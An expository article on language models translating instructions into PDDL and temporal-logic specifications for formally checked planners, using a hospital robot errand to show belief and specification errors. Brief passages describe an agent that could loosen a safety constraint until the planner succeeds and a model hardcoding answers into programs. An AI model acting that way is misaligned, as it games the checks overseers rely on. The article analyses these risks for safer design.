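# Language models as translators for formally checked planners

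## What a checked plan guarantees and what it takes on trust

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known situation to a desired one. A symbolic planner does this by searching over logical statements. It takes the rules of the setting, the current facts and the goal, and either returns a list of actions or reports that it found none. Since the whole problem is stated in logic, a second program can check the result. A plan, or a program that makes decisions, is formally checked when a proof, a model checker or a plan validator has shown that it satisfies a logical specification, relative to a given model and set of facts.

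Engineers traditionally wrote those statements by hand, or wrote the code that derived them from sensor readings. Some autonomous systems now leave the job to a language model, or to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model, its prompts and the parsers that process its output form an interpretation module, which turns instructions, camera images or documents into logical statements for the planner. The formal check covers what follows from those statements, but not whether they are true or whether they express what the person meant. Designers of verified robots faced a version of this problem before language models came into use, and their way of handling it gives a baseline for judging whether the problem has grown.

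### A hospital errand as a planning problem

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot, "Take the blood samples to the lab, and keep out of any ward being cleaned." The robot and the samples are at the nurses' station. The route to the lab through Ward 3 takes 4 minutes, and the route through the service corridor takes 7.

A planner needs three things here. The domain model describes which actions exist, when the robot may take each one and what each one changes. The starting state lists the facts at the outset, and the goal states what must hold at the end. The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the first international planning competition. In PDDL the robot's main action looks like this:

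```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot_at ?from) (link ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot_at ?from)) (robot_at ?to)
               (increase (total-cost) (minutes ?from ?to))))
```

The robot may move between two places if it is at the first and a link joins them; afterwards it is at the second, and the clock has advanced. Two more actions, for picking up and putting down the samples, complete the domain model. The errand itself goes into a second file, shown here without the travel times:

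```
(:init (robot_at station) (at samples station)
       (link station ward3) (link ward3 lab)
       (link station corridor) (link corridor lab)
       (cleaning ward3))
(:goal (at samples lab))
(:constraints
  (always (not (and (robot_at ward3) (cleaning ward3)))))
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

Predicates, such as `robot_at` and `cleaning`, are properties or relations. A predicate applied to named objects, such as `cleaning(ward3)`, is a fact. The constraint expresses the second half of the nurse's sentence for Ward 3, the only ward on the map: the robot must never be in Ward 3 while the ward is being cleaned.

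The starting state lists only true facts, and the planner assumes that any fact not on the list is false. This convention, called the closed-world assumption, is hard to do without in a large hospital, where false statements vastly outnumber true ones. But it means the planner cannot distinguish "nobody is cleaning Ward 3" from "nobody recorded whether anyone is cleaning Ward 3", because the list has no entry in either case.

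The word "always" in the constraint comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. A plan produces such a sequence, with one state before the first action and one after each action. Four LTL operators are enough to express most robot requirements.

| Operator | True at a state when | Hospital reading |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box p$ ("always") | $p$ holds there and at every later state | the robot is never in Ward 3 during cleaning |
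| $\Diamond p$ ("eventually") | $p$ holds there or at some later state | the samples reach the lab |
| $\bigcirc p$ ("next") | $p$ holds at the following state | the robot's next position is the corridor |
| $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ ("until") | $q$ holds there or later, and $p$ holds at every state before that | the robot stays out of Ward 3 until cleaning ends |

The operator $\mathcal{U}$ ("until") is stricter than the English word. If cleaning never ends, $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ is false, even if the robot stays outside forever. Requirements of the form $\Box \neg \mathit{bad}$ are called safety properties, and those of the form $\Diamond \mathit{good}$ are called liveness properties.

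### The same check, with one line missing

Given the files above, the planner sends the robot down the corridor because the Ward 3 route would break the constraint. A plan validator can confirm the result by stepping through the actions, testing each precondition, applying each effect, and checking the constraint at every state and the goal at the last one.

Suppose the line `(cleaning ward3)` is missing, perhaps because the camera missed the wet-floor sign or the interpretation module skipped a sentence in the cleaning notice. Under the closed-world assumption, cleaning(ward3) is then false, so the robot can be in Ward 3 without violating any constraint, and the planner picks the shorter route through it. The validator checks the new plan step by step and passes it, and the robot drives into a ward where someone is mopping.

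| Ward 3 in reality | cleaning(ward3) listed? | Route | Formal check | Nurse's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning under way | yes | corridor, 7 min | passes | kept |
| cleaning under way | no | Ward 3, 4 min | passes | broken |
| no cleaning | yes | corridor, 7 min | passes | kept, 3 min lost |
| no cleaning | no | Ward 3, 4 min | passes | kept |

The check passes in all four rows, and it is right to. "The plan is correct" means that if the domain model describes the robot's actions properly, and if the listed facts (and only those) hold at the start, then these actions reach the stated goal without violating the stated constraints. Write $D$ for the domain model, $I$ for the starting state, $G$ for the goal, $C$ for the constraints and $\pi$ for the plan. The validator establishes

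$$D, I, \pi \models G \wedge C$$

and every symbol to the left of $\models$ is an input that it accepts as given. It accepts $G$ and $C$ as given too, so a plan can also be correct by the wrong standard. *Belief error* is the name used here for a wrong or missing fact about the current state, and *specification error* for a wrong or missing goal, constraint or rule. The missing cleaning fact is a belief error. Specification errors are no less open a problem: *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on the safe deployment of language-model agents, lists the automatic conversion of informal intent and domain policies into verifiable form among its key open problems.

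### Checking every combination of beliefs

A plan is a single sequence of actions. Many robots instead run a decision program, which can behave in very many ways because it reacts to information as it arrives. Model checking handles this by exploring all possible executions and testing a temporal formula on each. If an execution violates the formula, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies the technique to a design that separates deciding from sensing. The decision-maker is a "rational agent" of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) kind. Its beliefs are the statements about itself and its surroundings currently in its database, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. An abstraction engine between the sensors and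 the agent turns continuous readings into discrete beliefs. In one test case, involving satellites, the agent cannot directly use a reading such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" because it reasons with statements like "a thruster is broken".

The verification takes advantage of this narrow interface. The team first went through the abstraction engine's code and listed every belief it could pass on. For a single satellite, these covered whether it was close to a position, whether a thruster was broken, which fuel line a thruster was using, and whether it had a route to a position. They then replaced the abstraction engine and everything beneath it with a generator that supplies or withholds each belief at random. The model checker follows every branch of a random choice, so the agent's program is checked against every combination of the listed beliefs, including absurd ones. In a cruise-control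 example, the driver could be braking and accelerating at once, which Dennis and colleagues note a faulty sensor might well report.

Model checking found real mistakes in the satellite code, which engineers had written without verification in mind and had already tested in simulation and on hardware. It turned up situations the agent had no plan for, such as learning of a broken thruster after aborting the manoeuvre. But checking takes much longer when more failures are possible. With no thruster failures allowed, the checker examined 33 states in 10 seconds; with possible failures in all three thrusters, a related property took 16,609 states and about 79 minutes. For one stronger property, the team could let only one thruster fail because the full version grew too large. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so that new beliefs arrive only when the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM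 Agents* (2026), a survey, puts plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings within reach of current verifiers, so the four-action hospital errand is well within their limits. It puts plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings beyond their reach.

### From "nothing bad happens" to "the agent believes nothing bad happens"

What can such a check prove about a robot when its model contains no world, only a stream of arbitrary beliefs? It cannot prove the usual safety property. Dennis and colleagues therefore replace

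$$\Box \neg \mathit{bad}$$

with

$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}_{agent} \neg \mathit{bad}$$

where $\mathbf{B}_{agent}$ stands for "the agent believes that". The first formula says that nothing bad ever happens. The second moves the claim inside the agent, and its practical meaning is that the agent never chooses an option that it believes to be bad. Liveness changes in the same way, from $\Diamond \mathit{good}$ to $\Diamond\, \mathbf{B}_{agent}\, \mathit{good}$. For the cruise-control agent, one property they verified was that whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

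Read strictly, $\mathbf{B}_{agent} \neg \mathit{bad}$ requires the agent to believe that nothing is wrong, which is more than lacking a belief that something is. The closed-world assumption removes the difference, since an agent with no entry for cleaning(ward3) counts as believing that there is no cleaning. It therefore matters a great deal whether the designer writes each predicate to represent safety or danger. The cruise-control program accelerates only if the belief "safe" is present and the belief "driver brakes" is absent. If "safe" is missing, the car doesn't accelerate, but if "driver brakes" is missing, the program has one less reason to hold back. The hospital's cleaning(ward3) is more dangerous to lose for the same reason as "driver brakes".

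*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a practical reason to settle for the weaker property. Nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what effect an action will have, and a proof of $\Box \neg \mathit{bad}$ would be a proof about an approximation. Dennis and colleagues add that the assumptions behind such a proof tend to be hidden in the environment model from its users, and sometimes even from the people who wrote it.

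The other reason comes from how people judge one another. Fisher and colleagues hold that a person behaves safely if they consider all the information available to them and competently make the safest decision they think possible. They call a robot "innocent" if it causes harm because its information about the world was wrong. It is much more serious if the robot had information about the danger and went ahead, and verification can rule that case out. They connect this with certification, where the safety case for an aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep it safe, whereas engineers can examine an autonomous system's choices directly.

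The practical argument holds up well. The analogy with people is weaker when an interpretation module supplies the beliefs, because the analogy depends on the phrase "all the information they have access to". A search robot whose sensors cannot detect a survivor under rubble never had the information. But if the hospital robot's input included the cleaning notice and the language model left it out, the system had the information and lost it before it reached the planner. The decision program is still not at fault in Fisher's sense, but people would be less forgiving of a porter who had the notice in hand and walked into the ward anyway.

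### The perception gap

Dennis and colleagues show which assumptions are needed to turn a proof about a robot's beliefs into a proof about the world. In their search-and-rescue example, a robot looks for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. Model checking established that, if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person if and only if one is in its square, it believes it has reached a square if and only if it is there, and the person stays put, since the proof fails if the person can move.

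The same exercise for the hospital is short. Suppose the model checker has verified $\Box\, \mathbf{B}\neg(\mathit{robot\_at}(\mathit{ward3}) \wedge \mathit{cleaning}(\mathit{ward3}))$. Provided its beliefs do not contradict each other, the robot then never believes both that it is in Ward 3 and that cleaning is under way there. Add two assumptions:

$$\Box(\mathit{robot\_at}(\mathit{ward3}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{robot\_at}(\mathit{ward3}))$$

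$$\Box(\mathit{cleaning}(\mathit{ward3}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{cleaning}(\mathit{ward3}))$$

Under these assumptions, a robot in Ward 3 during cleaning would believe both that it was in Ward 3 and that cleaning was under way. The verified property rules out holding both beliefs at once, so the nurse's rule holds in the world. Safety needs only one direction of the second assumption, that the robot believes there is cleaning whenever there is. The robot loses 3 minutes to each false alarm but breaks no rule.

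The verification establishes neither assumption. Its proof does not cover the *perception gap*, which is the difference between what a verified decision layer believes and what is true. Fisher and colleagues end by splitting the analysis of an autonomous system into two questions, whether it makes only correct choices given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are, and say that their article deals with the first. Dennis and colleagues hoped to add probabilities later, and give the example of a theorem that would assume sensor data is correct 98% of the time. Its conclusion would still concern how often the agent avoids *believing* that it has reached a bad state.

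The rest of the BDI design does not close the gap either. A BDI agent normally has a belief revision function, a routine that processes new information before storing it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the routine as ensuring that incoming percepts do not logically conflict with existing beliefs. It therefore accepts a false statement that is consistent with the others, and it has nothing to test when a statement is missing. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises the BDI framework for not modelling perception explicitly and for assuming that outside events are simply presented to the agent.

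### The design in 2026

Specialists in robot verification still recommend this division of labour. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a June 2024 workshop whose 30 participants included Dennis and Fisher. One architecture they want researchers to develop into a reusable, verified pattern combines a perception filter, a certified planner and a safety shell, which is an independent layer that intercepts unsafe actions. They advise practitioners to attach a contract to each perception or machine-learning component, stating its assumptions, operating range and confidence, and to make that contract visible to the agent's beliefs. In the hospital example, this would mean writing down the two assumptions and making somebody responsible for defending them. These recommendations are expert advice, and the report includes no measurements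 of how much safer such contracts make a robot.

Farrell and colleagues also acknowledge that traditional verification techniques usually do not capture perceptual uncertainty well. They give the example of a car that detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. They add that some errors are more serious than others, since mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. In the table of hospital outcomes, too, some errors matter much more than others.

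*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same people, restricts learned components to narrow functions such as vision classification. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions for a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. If the rover turns away from a waypoint, it can explain that its sensors indicated an obstacle and show the operator an image. The explanation alone reports only the agent's belief, which the operator can check against the image.

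A vision classifier of that kind chooses from a fixed list of labels. The proof by Dennis and colleagues also relied on a fixed list. They found every possible belief in the abstraction engine's code, then tried every combination. A language model's code contains no such list. Unless the designer imposes one, the module can produce a predicate that isn't defined in the planner, or write a new constraint where the designer expected a fact.

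## Deciding what the language model is allowed to write

The files for the hospital errand have four parts that an interpretation module could write: the goal, the starting state, the safety constraints and the domain model. A designer can let the module write all of them or only one, and have ordinary code reject anything else it writes. That choice determines which kinds of error the language model can cause, however accurate it is.

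### Belief errors and specification errors

A classical vision classifier in the hospital robot can cause only belief errors, because fixed code turns its label into a fact. At worst, the planner works from false information about the ward. A language model that writes goals, constraints or action rules can also cause specification errors, such as changing the destination or deleting the rule about cleaning. These errors change the standard that the validator applies.

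Engineers also make specification errors, but in a file that colleagues can review and that stays the same from one errand to the next. A language model may write a new specification for every instruction, seconds before the robot acts on it, with no review unless the designer adds one.

| Input | A wrong entry | What the robot does | When the planner reports a problem | What the proof still covers |
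|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | `(robot_at lab)` instead of `(at samples lab)` | drives to the lab without the samples | if nothing can reach the stated goal | the robot keeps the constraints, as far as its beliefs are true |
| Starting state | `(cleaning ward3)` missing | drives through the wet ward | if the error leaves no plan | the robot never does what it believes to be forbidden |
| Safety constraint | the rule forbids only *stopping* in Ward 3 | drives through the wet ward | if the rule is too strict for any plan | the robot obeys the rule as written |
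| Domain model | putting samples down in a place doesn't require being there | "delivers" them from the nurses' station | if the rules are too strict for any plan | the steps follow from rules that the real robot doesn't obey |

The fourth column has a simple explanation. Write the set of acceptable plans as

$$\mathit{Plans}(D,I,G,C)=\{\pi : D,I,\pi\models G\wedge C\}$$

A planner reports failure when it finds no plan in this set. If the correct problem has a solution, an error that only adds plans to the set can never trigger that report. Deleting a constraint adds plans, but deleting a fact can add or remove them. The `move` action requires `link(station, corridor)`, so leaving that fact out removes plans and may leave none. The constraint mentions `cleaning(ward3)` only under a negation, so leaving that fact out adds plans, and the planner picks one of them without reporting failure.

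Experiments show the same asymmetry. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, had six models turn scheduling problems and logic puzzles into programs that compute the answer. When a program crashed or found no plan, the model received the message and could revise. Revision repaired most of those cases but did not help when a program returned a wrong plan, because the model received no message about the error. The team also examined 80 faulty programs by hand. Most of the semantic errors were wrongly defined constraints, such as treating a start time as an end time.

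### From one line to the whole file

In the narrowest design, the language model writes only the goal. An expert has fixed the domain model and the constraints, and other hospital software supplies the facts. For the nurse's errand, the language model's whole output is `(at samples lab)`. A wrong line can send the samples to the wrong place, but the safety proof is as strong as it was without a language model. However, the language model can't express the half of the nurse's sentence about keeping out of wards during cleaning. The robot follows that rule only because somebody foresaw it, and a nurse who wants a different restriction can't add it. The next section covers how accurately models translate goals.

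In *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a system for indoor errands, a vision-language model writes only part of the planning problem. It reads the instruction and images of the relevant places, then writes the objects, their states and the goal. Ordinary code writes the robot's position, the state of its hands, the map, the doors and the travel costs, and the system explicitly forbids the model to write facts about the robot. An earlier system learned most of the domain model from videos of manipulation, and a program added rules for navigation, doors and a second arm, so no expert writes it, and neither does the language model at run time.

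Ye and colleagues tested this division of labour by comparing it with a version in which the model wrote the entire problem file. On 50 tasks in a mapped building with 18 doors, the full system succeeded about 84% of the time with one arm, with or without closed doors. In the comparison version, success fell to 66% without closed doors and 31% with them, and the model took about twice as long. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of encoding large maps and getting the syntax right. The doors also illustrate the asymmetry above, because `has_door` blocks movement until the robot opens the door. If the model omits that fact, the file describes an open passage where there is a closed door.

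About 16% of the full system's runs failed. Misunderstood instructions, which are specification errors, accounted for roughly an eighth of the failures. The largest group was wrong or missing object states, which typically made the problem unsolvable. The tasks that Ye and colleagues quote, such as putting a mango in the fridge, specify a result but no prohibitions, so the count could not include dropped prohibitions. It therefore doesn't show that specification errors are a minor concern.

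*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which made this kind of pipeline widely known, let the model write slightly more. It assumed that an expert had supplied the domain file and used GPT-4 to write the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner solved the problem, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English. GPT-4's first attempt at a block-stacking problem looked like proper PDDL, but it used a predicate, `empty`, that the domain didn't contain, and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. Adding one worked example to the prompt fixed both errors.

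With that example, LLM+P found optimal plans for 90% of the block-stacking problems, against 15% when GPT-4 planned by itself. Without it, the success rate was zero in all seven domains. Floor-tile painting stayed at zero even with the example, because the model left out facts such as which tiles were connected, which made the problems unsolvable. Most of the system's failures came from faulty problem files like these. Such failures are harmless because the planner finds no plan, so the robot doesn't move. Block-stacking actions need facts to be present (a block must be clear before the robot lifts it), so a missing fact prevents a plan, but a missing cleaning notice would not prevent one.

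In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the language model write the domain model as well. One language model drafts the domain and problem files, and other language model agents refine them using logs from the planner and validator. These agents fix syntax, resolve ambiguities and adapt the files to the solver without human intervention. On four long-horizon planning tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 90% to 100% of the time with this system and 7% to 49% when planning directly. The gain depends on the model and the task. Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% either way, and on calendar, meeting and trip problems GPT-5.4 did about equally well with and without the planner.

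The plan is guaranteed to be correct only "with respect to the specification", and here the model wrote the specification. Suppose the corridor is closed while Ward 3 is being mopped, so the errand has no permitted plan. If the domain and constraints are fixed, the planner reports failure and somebody has to decide what to do. An agent that revises the files until the planner succeeds could loosen the cleaning rule instead, and the validator would pass the result. On a benchmark, comparing the plan with the known answer exposes that kind of change, and La Malfa and colleagues had another language model make this comparison, but a hospital errand has no known answer.

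The most permissive design lets the language model write both the system to be checked and the property to check it against. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) start from a plan in English. The language model translates the plan into a state-transition system, with variables for facts and guarded updates for actions, and translates the goal into an LTL formula of the form "eventually, the goal holds". A model checker then looks for a counterexample. Both translations come from the same reading of the text, so if the language model consistently misreads the destination, the system and the formula will still agree and the checker will not catch the mistake.

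With GPT-5, the formal route correctly classified 95.9% of plans as valid or invalid when the translation parsed. The translation didn't parse in 6.9% of cases, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. GPT-5 classified 99.6% correctly when asked to judge the plans directly, with no formal step, so on this test the translation introduced more errors than the checking removed. Ramani and colleagues also found several cases in which the translated model passed verification without fully capturing the plan's intent. The formal route does produce a file that an engineer can inspect, which a direct judgment doesn't.

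The file loses its value if there are no limits on what the model may write in it. Amonkar and colleagues let models write free-form Python, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out an answer in its reasoning and then wrote that answer into the program, with no constraints or search. Such a program runs without errors but gives a reviewer nothing to verify. A designer who wants a reviewable translation should therefore accept only declarations from the model and give it no access to the solver.

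### The model as proposer, with critics to decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, object to using language models merely as translators for planners. They want the model to propose whole plans and external critics to test them. Hard critics check correctness; for a PDDL problem, this could be a plan validator. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may be language models. The critics' feedback goes back to the model, and the framework only outputs a plan that passes every hard critic. With a validator as critic, success on block-stacking problems reached 82% within 15 rounds.

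Critics are attractive partly because they can check constraints that a planner's input language cannot express, since they only have to test a finished candidate rather than search for one. A designer can also add a critic for a budget or a timetable without changing the others. The system's soundness comes from the hard critics, so it does not depend on the proposer's reliability, though a less reliable proposer needs more rounds.

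Newer results weaken the claim in the title of the paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, who cited results in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in the style of the International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name.

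The case for critics still holds, because it doesn't depend on language models being bad planners. A model that solves 245 of 360 tasks still can't guarantee that any particular plan is correct, and Corrêa and colleagues ran each plan through a validator and discarded those that failed. They also gave the models tasks already written in PDDL, so the experiment shows that models have become good at search but doesn't test whether they can write the PDDL files.

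The critics can't check whether their own inputs are correct. The paper calls a plan that passes the validator "guaranteed correct by its model", and that model consists of the inputs that any validator takes as given. Without the cleaning fact, every hard critic would accept the Ward 3 route.

Kambhampati and colleagues assign this problem to people. A domain expert works out the action rules with a language model's help and approves them once per domain, and the end user helps to complete the problem statement once per problem. In their travel-planning study, language models wrote the code for the hard critics and, with light human supervision, listed the kinds of critic needed. Expert approval suits a domain model, which rarely changes, much better than it suits the starting state, because an expert won't check the robot's information about wet floors several times an hour.

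### A fixed list of predicates or an open one

The designer also has to decide which words the model may use, whichever inputs it writes. If the list of predicates is fixed, code can reject any predicate that isn't on it. Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, replace free text with tool calls. The model declares objects, facts and goals one at a time or in batches, and planning software stores the problem. The software rejects unknown types, undeclared objects and predicates with the wrong number of arguments. With this method, two open-weight models formalized 98–100% of 2,550 problems correctly, where a problem counted as correct only if it had no missing or extra declarations.

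These were three toy domains with templated descriptions, in which every request had a matching predicate. Real users may make requests that no predicate matches. Suppose the nurse says, "Keep out of Ward 3, the patients are asleep," and the list has no predicate for sleeping patients. The module can drop the request, or it can use the closest available predicate and write `cleaning(ward3)`. With that entry, the robot takes the corridor, as the nurse wanted. But when the cleaning system next marks the ward as finished, it deletes the fact, and the robot drives in among the sleeping patients. Saraiva and Kirste's checks would accept the entry because its type, object and argument count are all valid. A designer can reduce the problem by letting the module answer explicitly that no predicate fits, which stops the errand and returns the question to the nurse, but this means more interruptions.

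An open vocabulary would let the module write `patients_asleep(ward3)`, but then something has to connect the new word to the rules. If the domain file is fixed, the planner can reject the undeclared word, as it could have rejected `empty` in LLM+P. But if the module may extend the domain, it can declare `mopping(ward3)`, list it as true, and produce valid files in which the constraint about `cleaning` never applies.

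An open list also rules out the exhaustive check by Dennis and colleagues, because nobody can try every combination from a list that is still growing. An invented predicate changes the set of inputs, so the proof has to be redone, and even then the agent's program may have no response to the new predicate.

With a fixed list, exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but it soon becomes impossible in practice as the list grows. UniPlan's domain has 79 predicates, and its test building held more than 100 objects. A single two-place predicate over 100 objects yields 10,000 possible facts, which have $2^{10000}$ combinations of true and false. By contrast, permission to enter any of ten wards could depend on ten facts, which have 1,024 combinations. It therefore makes sense to keep the facts that decide safety on a short, closed list and exhaustively check the decisions that use them. The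 language model can have a richer vocabulary for everything else, as long as no safety rule depends on it.

### Choosing predicates so that silence is safe

The planner treats a missing fact as false, so a designer can decide in advance what a missing fact will do. For the hospital robot, this means replacing `cleaning(ward3)`, whose absence opens the ward, with `confirmed_clear(ward3)`, whose absence closes it:

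```
(:constraints
  (always (or (not (robot_at ward3)) (confirmed_clear ward3))))
```

If the module skips a sentence or the camera misses the ward, there is no confirmation and the robot takes the corridor. The new design also needs a different assumption about perception. Before, safety required the robot to believe that there was cleaning whenever there was. Now it requires

$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{confirmed\_clear}(\mathit{ward3}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{cleaning}(\mathit{ward3}))$$

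together with the old assumption that the robot knows when it is in Ward 3. The module no longer has to catch every sign of cleaning. It has to avoid asserting a clearance that isn't real.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the module's error rates. Let $p$ be the chance that cleaning is under way, $o$ the chance that the module omits a true fact, and $f$ the chance that it asserts a false one. For simplicity, assume each error rate is the same for both predicates.

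| Predicate | Rule broken | Needless detour |
|---|---|---|
| `cleaning(ward3)` | $p\,o$ | $(1-p)\,f$ |
| `confirmed_clear(ward3)` | $p\,f$ | $(1-p)\,o$ |

With made-up values of $p=0.1$, $o=0.05$ and $f=0.01$, the change reduces violations from 5 to 1 per 1,000 errands but raises needless detours from 9 to 45. At 3 minutes each, the extra detours add 108 minutes. The change reduces violations whenever omissions are more common than inventions. The failures in LLM+P and UniPlan are only weak evidence that they are, because a benchmark that scores plans would not normally count an invented fact that did no harm.

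The weakest part of this argument is the assumption of equal error rates. Hospitals put up notices when cleaning starts, but not to say that a ward isn't being cleaned. Without any source of confirmation, $o=1$ and the robot takes the corridor every time, which loses 45 hours per 1,000 errands. If the corridor is also closed, the robot doesn't go at all. The hospital therefore has to produce evidence that a ward is clear, for instance by having cleaners sign it off when the floor is dry. The confirmation also needs an expiry time, because a planner treats a fact as true until an action changes it, and a ward that was clear at nine may be wet by half past.

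The module could still undo this by reading a noticeboard, finding nothing about Ward 3 and writing `confirmed_clear(ward3)`. That would restore the closed-world assumption inside the language model, where no validator can check for it. The simplest protection is to remove this predicate from the list of predicates the model may write and have ordinary code set it from the cleaners' sign-off.

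## Translating instructions into goals and constraints

Ordinary code can set the facts that determine safety, but it can't work out what the nurse wants. The interpretation module has to translate her sentence into a goal and constraints, and any mistake in that translation is a specification error.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into steps. *Lifting* finds the phrases that name conditions and replaces each with a placeholder. *Translation* turns the resulting sentence into a logical skeleton. *Grounding* links each placeholder to a condition defined in the system. The module then puts the grounded conditions into the skeleton to produce the formula. Some systems do everything in one pass, but the steps still help to locate an error.

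Suppose the nurse adds a deadline: "Take the blood samples to the lab and keep out of any ward being cleaned before noon." She means the samples must arrive before noon. Suppose also that the hospital now has a Ward 4 and the designer has added a fact, `noon_passed`, which a clock sets to true at noon.

Lifting should mark "the blood samples to the lab" as $p_1$, "any ward being cleaned" as $p_2$ and "noon" as $p_3$. The skeleton is then

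$$\Diamond(p_1 \wedge \neg p_3)\ \wedge\ \Box\neg p_2$$

In words, at some point the samples are at the lab and noon hasn't passed, and the robot is never in a ward during cleaning. Grounding links $p_1$ to `(at samples lab)` and $p_3$ to `noon_passed`. The phrase behind $p_2$ covers two wards. Write $c_3$ for "the robot is in Ward 3 and cleaning is under way there", and $c_4$ for the same in Ward 4. The assembled formula is

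$$\Diamond(\mathit{at}(\mathit{samples},\mathit{lab}) \wedge \neg \mathit{noon\_passed})\ \wedge\ \Box\neg(c_3 \vee c_4)$$

Each step can go wrong in a way that leaves a valid formula.

| Step | Plausible error | Faulty part | What the robot may now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | marks "keep out of any ward being cleaned" as one thing to achieve | $\Diamond\neg p_2$ | keep out once, at the nurses' station, then cross a wet ward |
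| Skeleton (scope) | attaches "before noon" to the prohibition | $\Diamond p_1 \wedge \Box(\neg p_3 \Rightarrow \neg p_2)$ | deliver late, and cross wet wards after noon |
| Skeleton (time) | leaves out "always" | $\neg p_2$ | obey the rule only at the start |
| Grounding | links "the lab" to the sleep laboratory | $\mathit{at}(\mathit{samples},\mathit{sleep\_lab})$ | deliver the samples to the wrong lab |
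| Assembly | joins the two wards with "and" | $\Box\neg(c_3 \wedge c_4)$ | cross either wet ward, since it can't be in both at once |

The missing "always" turns a standing rule into a one-time condition, because an LTL formula with no temporal operator describes only the first state. The same mistake is easy to make in PDDL. If the module writes `(not (robot_at ward3))` in the goal, the planner checks it only in the final state, when the robot is at the lab anyway.

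The lifting error resembles a difficulty that English and colleagues built into their test. One of their domains has an action called `avoid`, but in everyday language "avoid" usually means "never". A translator therefore has to decide whether the word names the action, as part of a condition, or means "never", as part of the logic.

Models also make mistakes with *implication*. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models handled most requirements in its benchmark well but often reversed the if-then in one of them. "Enter Ward 3 only if it is clear" means that if the robot enters, the ward is clear. The reversed formula requires the robot to enter whenever the ward is clear and also allows it to enter when the ward is not clear.

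### Good logic with the wrong names

English and colleagues built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, that scores the steps separately. They took 36 sentence-formula pairs from an earlier benchmark, wrote seven more, and used all 43 as templates to generate thousands of instructions in three domains: search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. Each entry also includes a short sample execution that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

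| Best result for each task | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton, with the phrases already marked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every phrase in a sentence | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Whole translation | 54% | 60% | 46% |

The perfect skeletons came from NL2TL, a framework with a small model trained for the task. Grounding was hardest in the warehouse, where the instructions use "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass. Errors also add up within a sentence. In search and rescue, the best model correctly grounded 82% of individual phrases but only 69% of complete sets. A module that grounded each of the nurse's three phrases correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only about 86% of the time.

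The bottom row probably overstates the systems' accuracy. A correct formula needs every phrase grounded correctly, so it is hard to see how 46% of warehouse translations could be right when the best grounding method reached only 13%. The paper also reports how often a formula accepted the good sample execution and rejected the bad one, and in eight of nine cases that figure is identical to the whole-translation score. A formula can pass that test with a wrong name in it. For example, "always A or B or C" can pass even if B is wrong, provided that neither execution depends on B. The 46% to 60% is therefore better read as how often formulas gave the right answer on two examples than as the share of correct formulas.

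The general-purpose models in these tests were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so the grounding scores are weak evidence about larger or newer models. A later result suggests that the method matters as well as model size. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier to choose names from a list instead of generating them. For "the blood samples to the lab", the classifier would first choose the predicate `at`, which takes an item and a place. It would then choose one name from the list of items and another from the list of places. It couldn't put a ward where an item belongs, but it could still choose the wrong lab, such as the sleep laboratory.

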